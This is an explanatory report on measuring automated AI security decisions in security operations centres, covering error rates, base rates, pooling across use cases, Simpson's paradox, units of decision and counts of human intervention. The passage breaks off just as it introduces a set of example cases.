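# Measuring automated security decisions: error rates by use case and counts of human intervention

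## What the error rates and intervention counts measure

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Much of its work involves small decisions, such as whether a login is an intruder's, whether an attachment is malicious, or whether to cut a server off from the network. AI systems now make or draft many of these decisions, and error rates and intervention counts help people check whether they are right. Error rates measure how often a system mistakes harmless activity for an attack, or an attack for harmless activity. Intervention counts record how many times a person changed, stopped or reversed what the system decided or did.

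### From events to containment

Computers, network devices and online services log events such as logins, opened files and connections to outside addresses. A large company can collect tens of billions of events in a day. Detection software raises an alert when events match the signs of a known attack or depart from normal behaviour. Endpoint detection software runs on individual laptops and servers, while a security information and event management (SIEM) system analyses logs from the whole organisation. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the SOC staff surveyed said endpoint alerts set off a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from ordinary users.

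The next step is triage, which means deciding whether an alert reflects a real threat and what to do with it. Usually a first tier of analysts triages alerts, a second tier investigates those the first passes on, and a third does forensics and hunts for attackers who set off no alert. If the threat is real, the SOC contains it by quarantining the email, suspending the account or disconnecting the machine.

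Security teams usually receive more alerts than they can read. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in which the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average, and the average organisation left roughly 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. Kohgadai is director of product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs and so benefits if teams are seen as overloaded. Still, uninvestigated alerts matter for measurement because an alert that nobody opens has the same result as one that somebody wrongly closed. In the survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material.

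### Which steps AI performs

In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) sort the techniques into four stages. Filtering removes probable false alarms before an analyst sees them. Prioritisation ranks the remaining alerts. Correlation joins related alerts into one account of an attack. Language models can help at any point by summarising cases, answering analysts' questions and drafting response plans. A real attack can be missed at any stage, but a miss is hardest to notice in filtering because nobody looks at the discarded alerts. Few of the 87 core studies tested a system in production or in the field, so a SOC will mostly have to measure its own error rates.

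How many SOCs use AI depends on what counts as use. Crowley found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use them informally, which includes analysts who consult a tool on their own. The survey has commercial sponsors, and its publisher, the SANS Institute, sells training in the skills that the survey finds lacking. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a figure of 39% for full production use, from a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents that investigate alerts. The questions and samples differ, and two of the three figures come from companies with a product to sell. But 36%, 40% and 39% are close, and "about two in five" is probably a fair estimate for AI as an organised part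 of the work.

Fewer teams let the software act. In Kohgadai's figures, 13% limit AI to read-only triage and 44% let it recommend actions that a person carries out. 30% let it execute low-risk actions by itself, and 13% also let it execute medium-risk ones. None reported full autonomy. Official guidance is at an early stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards institute NIST, makes AI-enabled defence one of its three focus areas.

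SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 practitioners about AI, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how it detects and responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The complaints were mainly about false positives, trouble spotting new threats, and confident output that turns out wrong, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). This survey also has potential conflicts of interest, since fourteen companies sponsored it, including Google and Microsoft, and its author, Bromiley (2026), lists Prophet Security as his employer in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*.

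Those complaints are about error rates, which few SOCs regularly report. The most common SOC metric in Crowley's survey, for the tenth year running, is the number of incidents handled. Crowley points out that a rising count is equally consistent with a SOC getting better at finding attacks or facing more of them.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose an AI system triages 1,000 alerts and the SOC later learns whether each one was a real threat, though in practice a SOC never learns this for every alert. Twenty were real threats and 980 were harmless. The system flagged 18 of the threats and 49 of the harmless alerts.

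| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a threat | 18 true positives (TP) | 49 false positives (FP) | 67 |
| Dismissed as harmless | 2 false negatives (FN) | 931 true negatives (TN) | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means that the system classified the alert as a threat, and "true" means that the classification was correct. Every common measure is a fraction calculated from these four cells.

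| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 49 / 980 = 5% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 2 / 20 = 10% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 18 / 67 = 27% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all alerts | 949 / 1,000 = 94.9% |

The error rates and precision have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that are wrongly flagged. The false negative rate is the share of real threats that are missed, and recall is the share that are caught (100% minus the false negative rate). Precision is the share of flags that are real threats, where a flag is anything sent to an analyst or that triggers an automatic action.

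Accuracy is the least useful of the five. A system that dismissed all 1,000 alerts would catch nothing, yet it would be right 980 times, or 98% of the time. Agreement with human analysts has the same weakness. In Kohgadai's survey, 30% of AI users said that the system's verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, but in this example a system that dismissed every alert would agree with a faultless analyst 98% of the time.

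### The base-rate problem

The system in the example flags 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless alerts. Because harmless alerts outnumber threats by 49 to 1, 49 of the system's 67 flags, or 73%, are false.

The share of real threats among all the cases is the base rate, here 2%. Writing b for it, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate).

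With b at 0.02, recall at 0.9 and the false positive rate at 0.05, precision is 0.018 / 0.067, or 27% again. If the same system had a base rate of one real threat in five alerts, precision would rise to 82%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it would fall to about 0.2%, or one real threat in more than 500 flags.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought the argument to intrusion detection. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves a trace in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector catches all 20 records and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Recall matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false positive rate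 reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson called his starting probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) have since provided some in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, which analysed 115 million network alerts collected from one working SOC between 2018 and 2022. Ndichu and colleagues, citing field measurements by Yang and colleagues, put the share of daily alerts linked to true attacks at around 0.01%. Other SOCs will differ, but this figure suggests that the 2% in the worked example is high.

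Low precision wastes time, and Axelsson believed that it would also quickly teach a security officer to ignore alarms, including real ones. The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target looks like an example. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that a newly installed tool detected the malware and that the SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. The paper suggests that scepticism about the alarm may explain the inaction, and adds that most SOCs distrust automatic responses because false positives are so common.

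The low base rate also makes the system look better when it is judged by its dismissals. Of the 933 alerts that the example system dismissed, 931 were harmless, so 99.8% of its dismissals were correct, yet it missed one threat in ten. A manager who sampled fifty dismissed alerts and found them all harmless would learn very little about the false negative rate.

### Two quantities under one name

Security people often use "false positive rate" for the share of flags that are false. In the example that share is 73%, while the actual false positive rate is 5%. The 73% is a valid measure (it is 100% minus precision, and statisticians call it the false discovery rate), but confusing it with the 5% makes comparisons between two systems worthless. The two are easy to confuse. Axelsson correctly defines the false alarm rate as the probability of an alarm given harmless activity, but a page later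 writes that "a 50% false alarm rate" with 100 alarms would be intolerable. He must mean that half of the alarms are false, because under his own definition half of a million daily records would set off an alarm.

The best-known figure of this kind is the 99% in the title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues, who surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven SOCs. The figure comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst at a British firm that monitors networks for clients: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is an estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of harmless cases that raised no alarm. In Axelsson's hypothetical installation, 98% of alarms are false at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Experience also varied within the study. One survey respondent found a single real threat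 in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

The interviewees also disagreed about what counts as a false positive. Many of the alarms were what one incident responder called benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, one intrusion-detection tool kept correctly reporting outdated versions of Java at companies that knew about them and had accepted them. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of such cases and does not necessarily measure how well the tools work. This distinction is fair to the people who write detection rules, but it changes little for a system that does triage, because its job is to tell benign triggers from attacks. If an AI system escalates the Java alert as an attack, that is a false positive for the AI system, even though the detection rule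 worked as intended.

A third source of confusion is the unit. Suppose the 1,000 alerts in the example came from a million logged events. The same 49 mistakes would be 5% of the harmless alerts but about 0.005% of the harmless events, and a vendor could accurately report either figure. Anyone given a false positive rate should therefore ask whether the denominator counts events, alerts or whole incidents.

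### Reviews and interventions

In a review, a person examines a system's decision, whether or not they change it. In a human intervention, a person changes, stops or reverses what the system decided or did. Approving a decision unchanged is not an intervention. Survey figures on oversight usually describe reviews. For example, Kohgadai reports that 57% of AI users require a human to review every verdict before closure, but this figure doesn't show how many verdicts the reviewers changed.

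Suppose an analyst reviews all 67 flags from the example before any action follows. She clears 45 of the 49 false ones and, by mistake, one of the 18 real threats. That makes 67 reviews and 46 interventions, 45 of them right and one harmful. Such mistakes are realistic. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 SOC employees reviewed real alarms from their own SOC and judged 83% of the cases correctly. An intervention is therefore evidence that a person disagreed with the system, but not by itself evidence that the system was wrong.

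The analyst stopped 45 of the 49 false positives before they did any harm, which the error rates alone don't show. The intervention count alone doesn't show that one of her 46 changes let an attack through, or that the 933 dismissals, which nobody reviewed, included two more attacks. If she had intervened only twice, it could have been because the system was excellent or because she was tired and approved whatever she saw, and the error rates would be needed to tell which.

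## Why one overall error rate misleads

The worked example assumed that all 1,000 alerts called for the same decision, but a SOC may give one AI system several use cases. A use case is one kind of decision, made on one kind of evidence and leading to one kind of action, such as suspending an account after a suspicious login. Vendors and some SOCs report a pooled rate, which is one error rate for all use cases combined. A pooled rate can be correct yet differ from the error rate of every use case. It can also rise in a month when the error rate fell in every use case, if a larger share of the decisions came from use cases with higher error rates.

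### An example month

Suppose a company's AI system decides which emails to quarantine, which accounts to suspend and which servers to isolate from the network. Suppose also that the SOC eventually learns the truth about every case. The figures below are invented.

| Use case | Harmless cases | Wrongly acted on | False positive rate | Real threats | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
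| Email quarantine | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Account suspension | 950 | 95 | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Server isolation | 180 | 36 | 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All together | 91,130 | 221 | 0.24% | 10,070 | 211 | 2.1% |

The system's error rates are much higher for servers than for all cases combined. It isolates one in five of the harmless servers it assesses and misses three in ten of the attacks on servers. Across all cases (the bottom row), it acts wrongly on only about one harmless case in 400 and misses about one threat in 50.

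Overall precision misleads in the same way. Of the 10,080 actions the system took in the month, 9,859 (98%) were against real threats. But only 14 of the 50 servers it isolated were under attack, so the staff who run the servers see an action that is wrong 72% of the time. Of the 140 accounts it suspended, 95 belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. The pooled rate also counts a wrongly quarantined newsletter and a wrongly isolated payroll server as one error each, although the second does far more damage.

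### How volume determines the pooled rate

The pooled false positive rate is the total number of false positives divided by the total number of harmless cases. Each use case's false positives equal its own rate multiplied by its own harmless cases. So the pooled rate is an average of the separate rates, weighted by each use case's share of the harmless cases:

pooled rate = (share 1 × rate 1) + (share 2 × rate 2) + (share 3 × rate 3).

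In the example month, 98.8% of the harmless cases involve email, 1.04% involve accounts and 0.20% involve servers. With these shares as weights, email adds 0.099 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, accounts add 0.104 and servers add 0.040, for a total of 0.24%. The overall false negative rate uses shares of the real threats as weights instead, and 99.3% of those threats involve email.

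Server isolation accounts for so few of the cases that it could fail completely without much effect on the pooled error rates. If the system had missed all 20 attacks on servers instead of six, the pooled false negative rate would have risen from 2.1% to 2.2%. If it had isolated all 180 harmless servers, the pooled false positive rate would have been 0.40%, which still looks low.

The example is extreme, but real SOCs also have uneven alert volumes. *SherAgent* (2026), which presents an AI system for investigating attacks, describes a SOC where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day need manual investigation. Cloud systems produced 80% of them, office Windows machines 12% and the security services run for clients 8%. If the harmless alerts split in the same proportions, doubling the false positive rate on the clients' alerts from 10% to 20% would raise the pooled rate by only 0.8 percentage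 points.

Even within one use case, accuracy averages performance on threats and on harmless cases, and nearly all the cases are usually harmless. In the tests reported in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 scored 97.1% accuracy on a set of network alerts. It classified every harmless alert correctly but missed one of the five real threats, so its false negative rate was 20%. Five threats are too few to estimate that rate with any confidence, and readers can't tell from the accuracy figure alone that there were so few.

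### A month in which every use case improves

In the second month, the company connects a new cloud service, and the AI system receives ten times as many harmless logins to assess. A new filter at the mail provider also halves the amount of harmless email that reaches the system.

| Use case | False positives, month 1 | False positives, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Email quarantine | 90 of 90,000 (0.1%) | 36 of 45,000 (0.08%) |
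| Account suspension | 95 of 950 (10%) | 855 of 9,500 (9%) |
| Server isolation | 36 of 180 (20%) | 34 of 180 (18.9%) |
| All together | 221 of 91,130 (0.24%) | 925 of 54,680 (1.7%) |

The error rate fell for every use case, but the pooled rate rose sevenfold because account decisions grew from 1% of the harmless cases to 17%, and the system makes many more mistakes on accounts than on email. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that it involves no contradiction, so it isn't a paradox in the mathematical sense. It happens when people combine ratios from several groups without accounting for the groups' sizes.

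It is possible to separate the two effects. If the system had handled the second month's cases with the first month's error rates, it would have made 1,031 false positives, a pooled rate of 1.89%. So the change of mix alone raised the rate from 0.24% to 1.89%, and the improvements then brought it down to 1.69%. In general,

change in pooled rate = sum of [new share × (new rate − old rate)] + sum of [(new share − old share) × old rate].

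The first sum measures the change in performance, and the second measures the change in the mix of use cases. The second sum is zero if the shares stay the same or if every use case had the same error rate at the start. Otherwise, a change in the pooled rate could come from either performance or mix.

A SOC that wants one trend line can hold the mix of use cases fixed by applying the second month's rates to the first month's volumes. This gives about 192 false positives, or 0.21%, down from 0.24% in the first month, which matches the improvement in each use case. Epidemiologists use the same method, direct standardisation, to compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations.

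The opposite error is more dangerous because nobody is likely to investigate a rate that seems to be improving. If a merger had doubled the harmless email to 180,000 messages and all three false positive rates had risen by a tenth, to 0.11%, 11% and 22%, the pooled rate would still have fallen from 0.24% to 0.19%.

*Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018) describes two real cases from other fields in which an overall rate misled analysts. At the University of California, Berkeley, a smaller fraction of female than male applicants gained admission overall, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. Among released prisoners, the rate of return to prison falls over time. Two groups with different, nearly constant rates can produce this decline, because the high-rate group returns sooner and those still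 free are increasingly from the low-rate group, so the decline doesn't show that each person becomes less likely to reoffend.

What happened with the prisoners could also happen in an alert queue. If a SOC fixes its noisiest detection rules first, the mix of alerts will change, and so will the AI system's pooled error rate, even if the system stays the same. According to *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018), scientists do not routinely check for Simpson's paradox in mixed data, so SOCs probably don't either.

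### Published results by category

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023) that aggregate metrics limit people's understanding of AI systems. According to the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, they want researchers to break down results by type of problem wherever possible and to release all results, including failures.

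Security vendors often publish much less detail. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its AI triage agreed with its own analysts more than 98% of the time. That figure covers only endpoint detections, so it is narrower than a total for the whole SOC, but it still combines threats with harmless alerts and laptops with servers.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system with seven workflows for problems such as changed credentials, unusual file access and logins from two places too far apart for one person to travel between. The system escalates an alert if any workflow flags it, so one oversensitive workflow could cause most of the false positives. The paper gives a single false positive rate of 14.2%, with no breakdown by workflow. It also describes the rate as "computed on non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth". Taken literally, those are real threats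 that the system dismissed, so the 14.2% would measure missed threats instead of false positives.

SIR-Bench, which Amazon Web Services published in April 2026, gives results by attack category. It is a set of 794 test cases for AI agents that investigate security incidents in the cloud. Its developers took 129 anonymised patterns from real incidents and replayed them in controlled cloud accounts, so each case has authentic logs. Security experts validated the correct answers. A language model then judged each investigation, starting from the assumption that nothing malicious had happened and giving credit only for concrete evidence. There are about six cases per pattern, so many are presumably variants of the same incident.

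The developers' own agent detected 97.1% of the real threats and wrongly flagged 26.6% of the harmless cases. This false alarm rate ranged from 17.3% for misconfigurations to 52.2% for malicious file execution. The developers have a plausible explanation. The agent could read only CloudTrail, Amazon's record of commands sent to its cloud services, which does not show which programs run or which files change inside a machine. They propose adding logs from the machines themselves, a remedy no one would have identified from the overall rate alone.

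The printed overall rate doesn't quite match the category rates, however. There were 319 harmless cases, so the overall rate corresponds to 85 false alarms. Recalculating the total from each category's printed rate and number of harmless cases gives about 100, or 31%. It isn't clear whether the error is in the category rates or the overall rate. The difference matters because the developers compare their agent with human analysts, who they say correctly reject 70–80% of harmless cases. With 85 false alarms the agent rejects 73%, which is within that range, but with 100 it rejects 69%, which is just below it.

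A second set of SIR-Bench results, which counts how often the agent discovered new evidence in cases that were real threats, has a similar problem. The share of cases with at least five new findings ranges from 7.4% to 61.2% across the four categories, yet the overall figure is 68.4%. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest rate in it. The overall share with at least three findings is 64.6%, but it should be no lower than the share with at least five, since every case with five findings also has three. The totals may cover different cases from the categories, or some of them may be wrong. The inconsistency is visible only because the developers published the breakdown.

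*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives a second recent breakdown, of missed attacks. The researchers replayed four days of recorded company logs, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They then gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, one at a time, and let them search the logs before deciding whether to escalate. Five existing designs each missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1%. It uses one agent to propose a verdict, a second to challenge it and a third to decide.

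| What the attacker was doing | Attack alerts | Missed by AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing addresses of hidden web pages | 126 | 2 |
| Scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses | 94 | 1 |
| Scanning for network services | 3 | 3 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 2 | 1 |
| All together | 225 | 7 |

AIDA missed four of the five alerts outside the two large categories. Tsegai and colleagues correctly say that the small categories can't support conclusions. The pooled rate can't support conclusions about them either, because it describes how well AIDA recognises two kinds of web server probing, which account for 98% of the attack alerts. An intruder who gains administrator rights is usually a more urgent problem than one who is still guessing web addresses.

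The breakdown by detection rule is another reason to treat the pooled score from the main test as weak evidence for AIDA's design. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule fired on any harmless activity in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. AIDA missed seven and, going by its published precision, raised 12 false alarms. The design probably still has merit, because AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with a wider variety of attacks, whereas the two-rule policy would be useless against almost any other kind of attack.

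### When a pooled figure is useful

Some questions are about totals. In the second example month, the system had improved at every task but made about four times as many false positives, 925 compared with 221. It locked 855 legitimate users out of their accounts, up from 95. The help desk needs to know these totals and can't work them out from the separate rates alone. Tsegai and colleagues likewise report the share of all alerts that each design sends to analysts, which was 18.4% for AIDA. A manager can use this share to plan shifts if the alerts take roughly similar amounts of time. Tsegai and colleagues warn against reading it without the false negative rate, because missed attacks also lower it.

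A pooled rate also gives a steadier trend line than the rate for a small use case. One more missed attack on a server would move the server isolation rate by five percentage points but the pooled rate by only 0.01.

Elastic, which sells security software, tracks how often AI verdicts in its own SOC match the reason an analyst gives for closing the case. That share rose from 60% to 92%. Elastic attributes the rise to the extra context it now gives its agents, such as written guidance for each detection rule and the outcomes of cases under the same rule from the past 30 days. A shift towards easier alerts could have contributed, but it would have to be very large to explain a 32-point rise, so most of the improvement is probably real. But a SOC deciding which cases to let the agents close on their own would need to know which rules produced the 8% of verdicts that don't match. Elastic's agents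 already look up past cases by rule, so the data for that breakdown exist.

A pooled error rate can mislead more when the separate rates differ more, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest. Pooling does little harm for Microsoft's threat detection agent, which searches security incidents for malicious activity that existing alerts missed and raises new alerts about what it finds. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports how customers graded 1,088 of these alerts over 120 days.

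| Stage of the attack | Graded alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 118 | 72.9% |
| Execution of malicious code | 197 | 80.7% |
| Activity after the compromise | 773 | 81.0% |
| Pooled | 1,088 | 80.1% |
| Simple average of the three stages | | 78.2% |

The last stage supplies 71% of the alerts, but the pooled precision would stay between 72.9% and 81.0% whatever the mix of stages, while the pooled false positive rate in the example month could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. Freitas and Gharib also ran a small test on ten complex incidents, in which they hid the alerts for one stage and checked whether the agent could recover the missing activity. It missed 30%, 41% and 32% at the three stages and 36% overall, so the pooled figure is again a fair description. The breakdown is still useful because 27% of the initial-access alerts were false, compared with 19% of those from the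 last stage. Freitas and Gharib suggest that early signs of an attack have little context and can look like harmless but unusual logins.

The simple average in the table removes the effect of volume by giving each stage equal weight. For the example month, it would be 10% for false positives and 14% for false negatives. Those figures are harder to ignore than the pooled rates of 0.24% and 2.1%, but they don't describe any actual set of cases, and 180 servers count for as much as 90,000 emails. The worst result in any group is a better figure to report alongside the pooled rate. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about using language models in place of survey respondents, recommends this pairing because the worst result describes the people most likely to be harmed by an error. For the example month, the pair would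 be a false positive rate of 0.24% overall and 20% for server isolation.

Splitting the data also carries a risk, because someone may choose the split that gives the answer they want. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) discusses how to divide results so that the parts reverse the conclusion of the whole. Such a split is legitimate when the data came from different sources, as at Berkeley, where each department admitted its own students. It is much less legitimate when a litigant looks for the split that best reverses the result and only afterwards finds a description for the groups. A vendor or SOC manager could do the same with a disappointing error rate, so the SOC should define its use cases before anyone sees the results.

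## Dividing the work into use cases and marking the high-impact decisions

Before it sees any results, a SOC can define its use cases by listing every decision the AI system makes. For each one, the SOC records the trigger, the evidence the system examines, the possible actions, and who or what those actions affect. The list for the example month has three entries.

| Decision | Trigger | Evidence | Possible actions | Affected |
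|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email quarantine | A message arrives | Sender, links, attachments | Quarantine or deliver | The recipient |
| Account suspension | A login looks unusual | Location, device, recent activity | Suspend or leave active | The employee |
| Server isolation | Endpoint software raises an alert on a server | Running programs, changed files, network connections | Isolate or leave connected | Everyone who uses the server |

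A first draft of such a list is usually longer because people write down every small variant. The SOC then merges the variants, keeping separate only those whose errors have different causes or consequences.

### Where to split and where to merge

Errors with different causes need different repairs. SentinelOne, which sells endpoint detection software, had two waves of false positives in 2026. In February an outside file-reputation feed wrongly listed a harmless file as malicious, according to SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), and the company corrected its own copy of the data the same day. In July, after an Apple update, SentinelOne's "Static AI" engine began to flag parts of Apple's operating system as malware, which made some Macs unstable, according to N-able's *Known Issue* (2026). The permanent repair was a new version of the software, according to SonicWall's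 *Capture Client* (2026). A SOC that counted both waves under one heading could not tell from the count that bad data caused the first and the engine caused the second.

The same mistake can also have different consequences depending on how the system is set to respond. Another SentinelOne release flagged old files from SentinelOne's own software. For many customers this only produced extra alerts, but N-able's *Advisory* (2026) warns that it could trigger automated responses under some policy settings. A SOC that sends laptop alerts to an analyst but lets the system isolate servers therefore has two use cases, even if the laptops and servers run the same detection software.

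The type of error that matters more can differ between decisions. GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), written for public agencies that buy AI, gives the example of a system that counts hikers in the woods. Mistaking a deer for a hiker does little harm, but missing a hiker could be dangerous. A gunshot detector has to avoid both types of error. In a SOC, a tool that suggests which alert to read first is like the hiker counter, and a tool that isolates servers is like the gunshot detector.

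Merging use cases is right when none of these differences exists. If the company in the example month has offices in two cities, and the system judges logins from both on the same evidence and with the same result, splitting them into two use cases would only halve the number of cases behind each rate.

The common heading "Endpoint alerts" is too coarse. Suppose the company later lets the system quarantine files on laptops, and the system wrongly quarantines 18 of 1,820 harmless files in a month, or 1%. Adding these to the 36 wrong isolations among 180 harmless servers gives 54 errors in 2,000 harmless cases, or 2.7%, which obscures the 20% error rate for servers.

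Defining a use case for each detection rule divides the work too finely. Suppose 40 rules can trigger a server isolation decision. The example month had 200 of these decisions, an average of five per rule, and only 20 involved real threats. At least 20 rules would have had no real threats, so the SOC couldn't calculate a false negative rate for them. The split can also hide a shared cause. If one maintenance job triggered twelve rules twice, it would account for 24 of the 36 wrong isolations, but a report by rule would show only twelve rules with two errors each.

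The SOC should still store the detection rule with every decision. It can then look for a faulty rule when a rate gets worse, without publishing 40 rates that mostly reflect chance. Even a use case with few cases needs its own rate if its errors do a different kind of harm from the others, as server isolation's do.

### What counts as one decision

The choice of unit can change an error rate a thousandfold, as the first worked example showed with events and alerts. The choice matters even more for an AI agent, because one investigation can contain several decisions.

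Suppose an intruder steals an employee's password with a phishing email. The company's computers log 4,000 related events, and its security tools raise 12 alerts. The agent groups the alerts into one incident and makes six decisions.

| Decision | Alerts | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the phishing email | 1 | Yes |
| Suspend the employee's account | 5 | Yes |
| Suspend a colleague's account | 1 | No, the colleague was travelling |
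| Isolate a file server | 3 | Yes |
| Leave the payroll server connected | 1 | No, the intruder was using it |
| Close an alert about an administrator's account | 1 | Yes, the work was routine |

The agent made two mistakes. Their share of the total depends on what the SOC counts.

| Unit | Total | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Alert | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Incident | 1 | 0 | 0% |
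| Action taken | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Decision | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Events make almost any system look good, since most of them never needed a decision. Incidents have the opposite problem of being too large. The agent correctly recognised a real attack, so on that count it made no error, although it locked out an innocent person and left the intruder on the payroll server. (If any mistake made the whole incident wrong, the error rate would be 100%, which is no more informative.)

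Alerts are a better unit, but their number depends on how noisy the detection tools are. If the colleague's trip had set off five alerts instead of one, the same two mistakes would have produced an error share of 6 out of 16, or 38%. A SOC that counted only alerts would also miss actions that happen without one. In April 2026, Datto's antivirus software could quarantine legitimate files while a computer was starting up, before the customer's policy settings had fully loaded, according to Kaseya's *Datto AV* (2026). A copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Datto incident* (2026) adds that these quarantined files "may not generate alerts".

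A SOC can't calculate a false negative rate from actions alone. A count of actions would include the Datto quarantines but leave out the payroll server, where the mistake was to do nothing.

The best unit is therefore the decision, meaning one choice between the possible actions, about one message, account or machine, in one investigation. Five alerts about the same account lead to one decision. If the agent later changes its verdict, that counts as a second. The agent's choice of which logs to search doesn't count, because a bad search does harm only through the decision that follows. Routine rechecks don't count either, because a system that checked a quiet server once a minute would add 1,440 correct decisions a day to the denominator.

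Each decision then counts toward its own use case. The investigation above adds one decision to email quarantine, two to account suspension, two to server isolation and one to administrators' alerts. *AI Performance Framework*, a set of proposed metrics on a personal project site, divides an agent's work in a similar way, with separate measures for alerts that the agent closes, alerts that it escalates and systems that it contains. The first two measures count alerts and the third counts systems, so a SOC that adopted them would have to avoid adding them together.

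One mistake can produce many wrong decisions. In February, a file that SentinelOne misclassified led to network quarantines at some customers. An affected customer should count every quarantined machine, because each was a separate interruption, but also record that they shared one cause. Fifty isolations from one bad entry in a feed are evidence of one fault, which one correction would fix.

### Why closing an alert is a decision

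Closing an alert is a decision not to suspend, isolate or investigate, and it can do as much harm as a wrong action. It is easy to leave off the list of high-impact decisions because it changes nothing on the network.

A single alert can have serious consequences, as a breach at the outsourcing company Capita shows. In March 2023 an employee's device downloaded a malicious file, and a high-priority alert followed within 10 minutes. Capita's target for responding to such an alert was one hour, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, but it took 58 hours to quarantine the device, and in that time the attacker exploited its systems. The breach affected more than six million people, and the British data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), fined the company £14 million. Capita's failure was a slow response rather than a wrong verdict, but an AI system that closed the alert as harmless would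 also have left the device connected, possibly for longer.

Security software can also close a case too early by marking a threat as resolved when it is still active. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* says that over 1.6% of its live scans of computers found malicious code still running after the endpoint software had marked the threat as resolved. Intezer sells a service that investigates alerts, so it has an interest in such findings. The figure is a share of scans, not threats, so it can't serve as a false negative rate. Still, it is a good reason to list "mark as resolved" as a decision alongside "close as harmless".

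### A test for high impact

A high-impact decision is one that would do serious or hard-to-reverse harm if it were wrong. The SOC can apply this definition by asking four questions about each possible outcome.

1. How badly would a mistake hurt one person or system?
2. Could the SOC undo the harm, as well as the action?
3. How many people or systems would the mistake affect, including those that depend on the one it hit?
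4. How long would the SOC have to notice and correct it before the harm became serious?

An outcome is high-impact if the total harm it would cause before someone is likely to correct it is serious, or is more than a nuisance and impossible to undo fully. Laws on high-risk AI use their own definitions, so marking a decision as high-impact in the register doesn't determine the system's legal status.

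Davis, a security researcher at Cisco, proposes a similar test in *AI Should Guide, Not Decide*, judging how serious an error is by its "blast radius", its reversibility and its effects on compliance and trust. The four questions leave out compliance and trust, which are hard to judge for a single decision, and add time, which matters in the cases below. Most of these cases involve ordinary detection rules or data feeds instead of AI, but they are still relevant because wrongly disabling a machine does the same harm whatever kind of software does it.

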